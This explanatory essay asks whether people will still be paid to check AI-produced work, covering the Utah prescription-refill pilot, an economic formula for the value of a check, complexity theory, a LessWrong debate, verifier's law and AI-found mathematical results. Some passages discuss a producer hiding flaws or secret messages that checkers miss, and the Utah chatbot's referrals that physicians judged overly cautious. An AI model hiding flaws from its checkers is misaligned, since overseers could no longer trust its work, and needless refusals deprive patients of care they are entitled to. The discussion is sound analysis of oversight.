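# Will people still be paid to check work when AI produces it better than they can?

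## What does it mean to check work, and when is a check worth paying for?

Checking AI output means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced and decides whether anyone should rely on it. Doctors, programmers and accountants already do some of this, and many people expect it to become a main source of human income as AI takes over producing the work.

A small programme in Utah shows what checking AI's work can look like. Since January 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for residents who already take one of about 190 common drugs. The chatbot gathers information from the patient, looks for drug interactions, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a Doctronic physician reviews every case in the first phase. The company's co-founder,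 Matt Pavelle, told the outlet that "the AI is still doing all the work."

The company published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician asked for more information instead, a second physician also did a review, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's own doctors. Utah's Office of AI Policy has since started an independent review.

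Generation is producing a candidate piece of work, in this case a recommendation to renew. Verification, or checking, is deciding whether that work is correct and fit for its purpose. The economist Li Gan (2026) draws nearly the same distinction in *Execution and Evaluation*, using the two terms in the title, and points out that a single occupation usually involves both.

Two numbers describe how good a checker is. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the checker rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the checker rejects. Both are needed, because a checker who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm.

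The Utah figures give a rough false alarm rate but no catch rate. If we take the second physician's word as final and count every renewal the first physician approved as sound, then 97 of every 100 recommended renewals were sound. The first physician held up 6 of those 97, a false alarm rate of about 6%. But no second physician looked at the 91 approved renewals, so any bad ones among them went unrecorded. Measuring a catch rate requires the ground truth (the correct verdict, however people eventually establish it) for the work that passed as well as the work that failed. Without it, a 91% agreement rate could reflect either a very good AI checked by a careful doctor or a mediocre AI checked by a tired one.

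The two rates tend to rise and fall together. After seeing how many referrals the physicians called overly cautious, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would mean fewer needless referrals, but it would also let more bad renewals through unless the system got better at telling them from good ones.

### Three services under one name

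Gan writes that evaluation supplies "verification, certification, responsibility, and judgment". Sorting these into three services helps show who will still be paid.

The most obvious reason to check work is to find errors. A checker might ask whether a chatbot missed an interaction between two drugs, or renewed a dose that the patient's doctor had since changed. The answers to these questions do not depend on who asks them.

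Deciding what is wanted is different from checking work. Someone had to choose which drugs to put on the Utah list and to leave injectables off it. Someone also has to decide how many needless referrals are acceptable to prevent one bad renewal, and a physician who calls a referral "overly cautious" is partly answering that question. A client who reads an AI-written brochure in which every sentence is true, and says it is the wrong brochure, is also deciding what is wanted.

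Checking work can also mean taking responsibility for it. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, and Utah could start the programme only because state officials there may waive laws for promising AI companies. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt. A doctor who signs off on a renewal puts their name and licence behind it, which is valuable to patients and insurers even when the doctor finds nothing wrong. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, expects companies to sell this as a separate service, which he calls "liability as a service", as Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

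Demand for each of the three may change differently. An AI that makes fewer mistakes, or a machine that finds them, directly reduces demand for people who find errors. It has less effect on demand for people who say what is wanted, because even a flawless assistant has to learn that from someone, although AI may become good at guessing it. Demand for someone to take responsibility depends on law and on who can bear a loss, so it could last however much better AI becomes at the work. A physician's fee in Utah pays for all three, and we can't tell from its size which one the payer cared about.

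### What one check is worth

Error-finding is the easiest of the three to price. The value of one check is

V = e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·R − c

where e is the error rate of the work, d the catch rate, L the loss from an error that escapes, f the false alarm rate, R the cost of a false alarm, and c the cost of the check. The first term is the loss that the check prevents on average. The second is the trouble that it causes by holding up sound work. What remains after subtracting the price of the checker's time is the gain from checking rather than using the work as it comes.

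Suppose an AI fills in customs declarations for an importer. One declaration in ten contains an error, and an error that gets through costs $2,000 in fines and delay. A clerk catches 60% of the faulty declarations and wrongly sends back 5% of the sound ones, which costs $100 each time. On average, each check prevents 0.10 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $120 of loss and causes 0.90 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.50 of needless rework. After paying $40 for the clerk's time, the importer saves an average of about $75 per declaration.

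Now the importer switches to a better AI that makes errors in 2% of declarations. The clerk's skill and pay stay the same. Each check now prevents $24 of expected loss, causes $4.90 of rework and still costs $40, so the importer loses about $21 per check. Checking breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 3.7%.

| Error rate of the AI | Loss prevented per check | Cost of false alarms | Most the importer could pay for a check | Value at a price of $40 |
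|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 | $4.50 | $115.50 | $75.50 |
| 5% | $60 | $4.75 | $55.25 | $15.25 |
| 2% | $24 | $4.90 | $19.10 | −$20.90 |
| 1% | $12 | $4.95 | $7.05 | −$32.95 |

The fourth column matters most to the clerk because it shows the maximum fee for a check, which falls from about $115 to about $19 even though the clerk hasn't changed. With these numbers, each percentage-point drop in the AI's error rate lowers the value of a check by about $12.

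Better AI therefore lowers the value of each check unless the stakes rise or checking gets cheaper. At a 2% error rate, the importer would break even again if an escaped error cost about $3,740, or if the check cost about $19. Restoring the original $75 gain through higher stakes alone would require a loss of roughly $10,000 per error, five times the starting figure. More training for the clerk could not restore that gain, because even a perfect clerk, who caught every error and never raised a false alarm, would prevent exactly $40 of expected loss per declaration, the same amount the check costs.

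*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads individual fields, such as amounts and dates, from financial documents. Human review of a field lowers the expected loss only when the probability that the field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. For the clerk, c/L is 2%, so even if r is zero, review is not worth its cost once the software gets more than 98% of fields right. The rule has no term for false alarms, though the paper lists errors introduced during review among the things a fuller model may need. The rule also implies that a firm should not use one confidence threshold for every field, since a misread payment amount and a misread fax number do not cost the same.

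The catch rate in the formula has to count only errors that are both found and fixed. An error that a checker spots but fails to fix costs as much as one that nobody saw, plus the checker's time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags likely mistakes in US food-aid payments and staff correct them. If the AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, reviewing only the flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. The number is also 17 if the AI still flags 80% but staff correct 60% of the real errors they review instead of 80%.

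The cost of checking varies more between kinds of work than the example suggests. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the economic case for a tool depends on what it costs to check the work relative to producing it. Confirming a figure that software has copied from a form takes far less effort than finding it, so the tool saves money even if someone reviews everything. In work that is mostly judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so a firm that reviews everything saves little by using AI.

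### When the AI is the better producer

The clerk in the example could presumably fill in a customs declaration unaided, but in some expert work AI now produces better answers than the people who might check it. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system starts with little information about a patient, chooses questions and tests, and revises its diagnosis as results come in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the expected diagnosis in 83%, while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system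 scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone on simulated cases, and a team of specialists might have done much better. Even so, the gap is wide. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reports that the researchers found the system's work-ups cost less than the doctors', so the gap did not come from reckless testing.

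The study compares how well physicians and MAI-DxO diagnose cases, but it doesn't measure how well anyone could check the system's diagnoses. The physicians worked up each case from the beginning, so their scores show how often they found the diagnosis themselves. The scores don't show how often they would have spotted a wrong diagnosis from MAI-DxO or rejected a right one. The hospital study that Microsoft plans with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, so it also appears to measure diagnosis rather than checking.

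This gap in the evidence is awkward because the formula makes a check look most valuable in cases like this, where the error rate is 17% and the illness is serious. The check's actual value depends on d and f. A physician might check by working out the diagnosis alone and rejecting the AI's answer whenever the two differ. If the physician is right in 36% of cases, spread evenly, then out of 100 cases this method rejects nearly all of the 17 wrong diagnoses but also about 53 of the 83 right ones, so only about one rejection in four is correct. A physician who instead compared the AI's diagnosis with the test results might do far better, since recognising that an answer fits can be easier than thinking of it, or might do worse, if a confident and well-written wrong answer is persuasive. We can't tell which from how often physicians produce the right diagnosis themselves.

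### Why the next hour sets the price

Economists usually measure the value of checking by what the next hour of it adds, which can be very different from how important checking is overall. Suppose the importer's better AI makes errors in 2% of ordinary declarations but in 10% of those for new suppliers, and that a batch of 1,000 contains 100 from new suppliers. Checking those 100 is worth about $7,500, so the importer would be worse off without its only clerk. But a second clerk would have only the other 900 declarations to check, and would lose the importer about $21 on each. Employers hire and bargain over pay with the next hour in mind, so a business that depends on checking may still have no reason to buy more of it.

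The same reasoning applies within a single piece of work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts written by another AI. The instructions counted each line looked up as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Nine lookups covered a whole draft, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. The reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate. Yet in a test on 25 faulty drafts for each level of effort, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. At an error rate of 2%, the first lookup therefore prevents nearly 4 minutes of expected loss for 3 minutes of work. The next two together prevent about 2 minutes of loss for 6 minutes of work, so a sensible reviewer would stop after one.

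Cheap production can also increase demand for checking by multiplying the outputs that somebody might want checked, and Catalini and two co-authors argue that this will make verification the scarce input. In Utah, the current plan is to check a smaller share of renewals as the evidence comes in. The original design called for a physician to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they went out, and then to review every decision for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare later reported that the second phase will sample 10% of cases. The company is counting on each review being less likely to find a wrong renewal, though such an error would still do a patient as much harm as it does now.

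## Is checking easier than producing in principle?

Checking an answer is sometimes harder than finding one, but many people who expect checking to remain human work rely on the belief that it is generally easier. If it were easier in all work, a physician could reliably judge MAI-DxO's diagnoses without being able to match them. The belief draws support from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need and describes a large class of problems whose answers are easy to check. The theory also describes problems that are harder to check than to solve, and some for which no general method of checking can exist.

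### Why a filled-in sudoku is quick to check

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed in it. The solver fills the empty cells so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains all the digits from 1 to 9. Checking a completed grid takes no skill at sudoku. The checker reads the 27 rows, columns and boxes, 243 digits in all, and confirms that the printed digits are unchanged. If a puzzle has 51 empty cells, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, a number with 49 digits, and the solver has to rule out all the wrong ones.

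A computer solves any newspaper sudoku in a moment, so complexity theorists ask how the work grows as the puzzle gets bigger. On a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, with 100 different symbols and 10×10 boxes, checking every row, column and box means reading 30,000 symbols. If half the cells are empty, there are 100⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill them, a number with 10,001 digits. With every known method, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles can grow exponentially with the size of the grid.

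The filled-in grid is a certificate, meaning extra evidence that makes it quick to check the answer "yes" to the question "does this puzzle have a solution?" NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fixed procedure can check certificates quickly, accepting at least one for every true "yes" and none for a false "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a procedure can answer that quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

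The P versus NP problem is whether NP contains anything beyond P, and it remains open. Most experts believe that it does. If they are right, some problems, including large sudokus, have answers that can be checked quickly but that no method can find quickly in every case. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician Cook (2024) gives an example on which the security of the internet depends. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. The AI researcher Jason Wei has collected everyday tasks with this property in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

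We would learn little about ordinary work from a proof that P and NP differ, or from a proof that they are the same. A proof that they differ would concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, whereas a customs clerk checks forms of roughly one size that nobody designed to be difficult. If they are the same, finding an answer could still take far more steps than checking it, because the theory counts a method as quick even if it takes n²⁰ steps on a problem of length n.

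The definition of NP also implies that a computer can do the easy checking it describes. A certificate counts only if a fixed procedure can check it, and a computer can run any fixed procedure. A few lines of code can check a completed sudoku, for example. People who hope to earn a living by checking would still have the work that comes without such a certificate, and the job of deciding what a certificate should prove.

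### Easier to make than to recognise

Prime numbers also supply a case where checking is harder than producing. A semiprime is the product of two primes, and making one is easy: 89 times 97 is 8,633. Checking that 8,633 is a semiprime takes more work for someone who hasn't been given the factors. The simplest method is to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, which succeeds at the 24th prime, 89. With two 1,000-digit primes, the multiplication still takes a split second, but nobody knows a practical way to tell that the product is a semiprime without finding its factors.

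If the producer hands over the two primes along with the product, checking becomes easy. The checker only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime, which a computer can do quickly. How hard a piece of work is to check therefore depends partly on what the producer supplies with it.

For some properties of computer programs, checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever.

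The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the procedure predicts that it would halt, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure is wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

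Rice's theorem later extended this to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none has. For example, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever leak a password.

Turing's and Rice's results limit a checker who must give a verdict on any program that arrives. *Design, Implement and Verify* remarks that this seems to make useful software impossible. Programmers avoid the difficulty by developing a program together with their reasons for trusting it, instead of starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove that it does what they want. Most employers are also free to be selective about the work they check.

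### The LessWrong exchange

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the halting example in a short post on the online forum LessWrong called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people believe checking is easier than producing because they have been thinking about problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. These problems therefore support the belief only where checking is easy, and the halting example shows that it can be false elsewhere.

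One commenter objected that the belief that checking is easier than producing comes from daily life. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

The same critic thought the halting example proved less than it seemed to. Suppose a buyer asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. The supplier can make a 12-inch pile without measuring anything. If the supplier instead delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the buyer would need precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall" to check it, but can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a buyer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

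A defender of the post replied that borderline cases are only part of the difficulty. A checking method has to work for every input that might arrive, and a dishonest producer will look for one that fools the checker. Being able to ask again doesn't help a buyer who can't see that anything is wrong. The defender also thought the everyday examples were a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work that is easy to check. Reviewing a paper, the defender said, is easy only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every problem, and if a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to do it.

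The critic answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work. Much of this disagreement is about L, the loss from an error that escapes. A checker who catches 60% of errors can be well worth paying, as the importer's clerk was, if the loss is moderate, but if it is catastrophic, the harm from the 40% that escape outweighs everything else.

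The critic did concede that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while the checker has to search everywhere. But AI systems could help the checker by pointing out security holes, which are usually easy to confirm once found.

Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on the same idea in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but if an AI model suggests one, they can judge far more easily whether it is a bug. Complexity theory also helped motivate debate, a method in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

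### What happens when the critic finds nothing

Another participant in the LessWrong exchange asked where this process ends. The AI points out a problem, the programmer fixes it, and the AI looks for the next one. The buyer eventually wants to be told that the code has no problems left, and nobody can confirm that by looking at one line.

Sudoku has the same asymmetry. A properly made puzzle has exactly one solution, so anyone who finds a second can prove the puzzle faulty by writing that solution down. A puzzle-setter who claims that there is no second solution generally has no proof that short. Complexity theorists put questions like "does this puzzle lack a second solution?" in the class co-NP, where a "no" answer has a short proof but a "yes" answer may not.

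Software testing has this problem too. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. This limit is not a reason for people to trust their own informal reasoning instead, as Luu argues in *Testing v. informal reasoning* in response to Dijkstra's remark.

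In Utah, a physician who holds up a prescription renewal can point to the reason, perhaps a drug interaction, and a colleague can confirm it in a minute. A physician who approves a renewal is accepting that nothing about the patient makes it unsafe. No single fact establishes that, so a colleague would have to go through the case again to confirm the approval.

Buyers can still estimate the chance that a flaw remains. Suppose 10 programs in 100 contain a security hole, and an AI critic finds 80% of the holes and never raises a false alarm. It gives a clean report to 92 programs, 2 of which have a hole, so a clean report lowers the chance of a hole from 10% to about 2.2%. A second critic that independently finds 80% of the remaining holes would lower it to about 0.4%, which might be low enough for a shop's website.

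The calculation assumes that nobody places flaws deliberately. A producer trying to hide a flaw will choose a kind that the critic misses, so a clean report is very weak evidence that the work is sound, however well the critic catches ordinary bugs. This is the defender's best argument, and measuring catch rates on honest mistakes doesn't answer it.

The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. The critic asked for an example of a security hole that remains hard to confirm after someone points it out. The critic had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise those tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

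The defender thought this absence of examples meant little, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. The defender added that juries are notoriously unreliable even though opposing lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. Another commenter replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court.

The critic's answer on evidence seems methodologically right to me, but a contest alone isn't enough to support it. Researchers can look for flaws that take 1, 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and in software they can settle doubtful cases by carrying out the attack.

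Contest entries are short programs, and judges can reward only the tricks they understand, so the contest probably favours tricks that people can explain.

### When many answers would do

The number of acceptable answers also affects which task is easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument. Let S be the set of all possible responses to a question and A the set of correct ones. Producing means naming any member of A, while checking means deciding whether a given response in S belongs to A.

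If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check someone else's by comparing the two. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who can only check might have to check a huge number of answers before finding the right one.

Producing a correct response gets easier as A, the set of correct responses, grows. Someone who draws at random from S, the set of all possible responses, and checks each one needs |S|/|A| attempts on average, or about a thousand if one response in a thousand is correct. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to describe.

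Their example uses graphs, sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Producing two graphs that are not isomorphic is trivial, since any two with different numbers of lines will do. Checking whether an arbitrary pair is isomorphic can be much harder. Counting dots and lines often won't settle the question, and two graphs with 20 dots each allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings, though good methods avoid trying them all.

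But checking can be easy even when there are many correct answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, so finding an odd number by random guessing takes two attempts on average, and the last digit is enough to check each guess. Checking is hard when the boundary between right and wrong answers is complicated.

Much office work has many acceptable answers, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones is complicated. Thousands of different brochures would satisfy a client, and an AI can produce one even if nobody can say precisely where that line is. The client may never need to know, if the AI can supply a brochure that is clearly acceptable.

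The argument for a single correct answer also depends on who is checking. In the LessWrong exchange, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the related argument that checking the answer to a fixed question need never be harder than solving it, because the checker can solve it again. This assumes that the checker can run the solver's method. The physicians in Microsoft's study solved far fewer of the hard cases than MAI-DxO did, so they could not check its answers by repeating its work. A checker who is less capable than the producer needs another way to judge the answer.

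People may also overestimate their ability to check because they confuse it with picking the right answer from a list. Anyone who can check answers can also pick, by judging each option in turn, but someone who can pick may be unable to check, because a single answer might be wrong. Picking can even succeed without understanding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose between answers without showing it the questions, and it scored 83% on a two-option version of the TruthfulQA test.

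Models asked to judge every option separately did about as well as they did at producing answers, and the smaller models did worse. To get a question right, a model had to accept the correct option and reject all the others. On a test with ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get only about 60% of questions right. The result is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to judge a single option.

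### The conditions that make checking easier

A certificate, such as a proof that a program is correct, helps a checker most, and a buyer can often insist on one. No procedure can decide for every program whether it computes a given function, but a computer can easily check a written proof that a particular program does. The buyer can demand the proof along with the program and reject both if the proof is too hard to follow. This moves most of the effort to the producer, which suits a buyer whose producer is an AI that doesn't tire. Someone still has to state what the program should do, because even a valid proof is useless if it is about the wrong function.

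Checking requires a clear standard, which many purchases lack. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post, Wentworth argues that most of the goods in an ordinary house have faults that their owners would pay to remove but don't notice. For instance, a badly placed chair and screen can cause neck pain hours later, and the owner may not connect the two. One commenter on the post adds that choosing the best fridge by one's own long-term values isn't in NP, because nobody can write down the test that the fridge must pass. Another replies that this makes it a different sort of task, to which complexity theory doesn't apply.

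Critics of the post also pointed out that it is easier to sit in a chair and find it comfortable than to build one. They are right about comfort, and for most chairs comfort is enough. Wentworth's answer is that when lives depend on an AI system and even one property it needs is hard to check, being able to check all the others easily doesn't make it safe.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, has a clear enough standard to check it against. The essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* proposes that AI should do most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating it, which the author expects to be "a lot easier" than producing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues reply in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of the research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which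 human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect errors to go undetected even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Adding more checkers would not fix this if their judgement were all flawed in the same way.

Checking is also easier when the buyer doesn't have to rule out a hidden flaw. A reader can confirm that a plan contains a budget by finding the budget. A LessWrong commenter noted that it is harder to confirm that the plan contains no secret message, because seeing the plan doesn't prove that nothing is hidden in it. How much this matters depends on how much loss a hidden flaw could cause and whether the producer has any reason to hide one.

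Finally, the buyer needs to be able to reject unclear work. Many websites, for example, don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in. Harmless HTML is easy to write, but it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless, so the sites accept only a simpler format in which visitors can do little damage. The sites lose some good contributions this way, but what they do accept is easier to check.

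A buyer can reject work without much harm only if they can get something better by asking again or can do without it. A website owner loses little by rejecting a fancy layout. But a physician who rejects every diagnosis that isn't plainly right may be left with a seriously ill patient and no better diagnosis.

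## Which kinds of work are cheap to check in practice?

In a 2025 essay, Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of checking them compares with the effort of doing them. This is more practical for an employer than complexity theory, which can't predict how many minutes a person needs to check a spreadsheet or a legal brief. Like sudoku, BrowseComp, a test in which an AI may have to browse hundreds of websites to find an answer that a few searches can confirm, is much easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, since the obvious check is to add them again. Some data-processing programs take as long to understand as to write.

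Other tasks take longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can also take longer than writing it.

Wei's most optimistic example is a website like Instagram, which a team of engineers takes years to build but any layperson can quickly confirm is working. A layperson can see that photos load and comments appear, but not whether the site exposes private messages to anyone who alters a web address. So how much work a check takes depends on which of the buyer's requirements it covers.

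Preparation can also make checking easier. Someone with the answer key to a maths competition can mark an answer in seconds, and LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, runs each program against test cases written in advance. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps in marking answers to "name a Dutch footballer", but a correct answer may be missing from it.

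With an answer key or a test suite, the buyer pays once instead of paying for each check. Suppose a test suite takes 200 hours to write and saves an hour of reading for each program. After 200 programs, it has saved as much time as it took to write, and checking the next 10,000 takes almost no human time. Demand for people who write tests therefore grows with the number of different tasks, whereas reading programs requires more people as the number of programs grows.

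### Verifier's law

Wei is mainly interested in what easy checking means for training AI. In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. This requires a way to score the attempts. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
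- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. One example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size.

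Work that is cheap to check is also the work that AI learns most easily, which is a problem for people who hope to earn a living by checking. No person could score thousands of attempts at once in a few seconds, so the second and third properties more or less require an automatic check. By the time an AI is good at such a task, its developer usually has an automatic way to check the work, and employers can use a similar one.

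The law does not hold for every task. The prime factors of a huge number are easy to confirm, but a wrong guess gives no clue about how to make a better one. Factoring therefore lacks the fifth property, so the scores can't guide training towards an answer.

A more important limit for human checkers is that some tasks are easy to check in training but hard to check in use. The published cases on which Microsoft tested MAI-DxO came with an expected diagnosis, which made the system's answers fairly easy to score, but a new patient comes without one. Likewise, a developer can train a forecasting system on past elections, but a client who buys a forecast of the next election has no result to compare it with. AI could become very good at such work while each new output remained hard to check. Demand for human checkers is probably most likely to last here, if people can check the work well enough.

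### Quick and slow checks in mathematics

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was probably the quickest major mathematical result to check in 2026. The conjecture is about maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which describes how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind must undo the first.

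In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map of three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that breaks this rule. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Anyone who can work with fractions can confirm this in a few minutes. *Jacobian conjecture solution* shows that a few lines of code can confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

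In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample is a map made of three polynomials, each with at most 120 coefficients to adjust. For the map's Jacobian determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero.

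Checking the counterexample created almost no work for people. Computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). Most of Tao's post is about why such a map exists, which the check doesn't explain. Tao used an AI chatbot to confirm several of the post's calculations.

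Checking the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced in May, required expert readers. The conjecture limits how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as more points are placed on a plane. No single drawing can refute a claim about growth. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the number of pairs grows as the number of points raised to a power only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, and someone has to follow a proof to check that rate.

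The AI's proof was quick to check only for people with rare training. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, to check it because he knew some of the number theory it used, and it didn't take him long to be convinced. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. Victor Wang thought that checking had gone smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

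Checking the AI's solution may not have taken much less work than finding the counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if similar experts had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution, they would have found one. But without the AI's proof, they would have had no particular reason to look. Wood also points out that this success doesn't show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs. Somebody has to read those too, which adds to the work of checking.

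By November, checking made up much of the human contribution to some papers. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. They credit the main ideas to the AI model 6.2 Astra. Their own work was "to first carefully verify, and then to simplify and clarify the treatment", as quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

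Computers could already check any one answer to this problem quickly. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta describe how to confirm, in time proportional to the size of the network, that a given set of connections is the cheapest. But the new paper claims that its method works quickly on every network, and confirming that requires checking a proof.

*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered initial versions of two results, and the authors simplified them, verified them and took full responsibility. Even in this field, checking may not stay with people. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), from the same month, discloses that two AI models helped to check and review the results. Mathematicians also rarely earn a fee for checking, since journals don't usually pay referees.

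### What a proof assistant leaves to people

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean is the most widely used in these cases. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof in Lean's language. A small core program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof is a certificate that can be checked without knowing where it came from or understanding the subject.

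In November, this method settled the correctness of a proof too long for anyone to read. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it came as source code for Lean, without a paper. The code is about 17 million lines long, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The work had taken months, but the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, confirmed the proof a day after its release and announced their "full confidence" in it, as Slashdot reported in *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

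*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions to ask about such a proof, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before this one was released. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. According to Huxiu's report, *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), dozens of people reproduced the result, and several independently written kernels checked it. Claude had completed one of those kernels.

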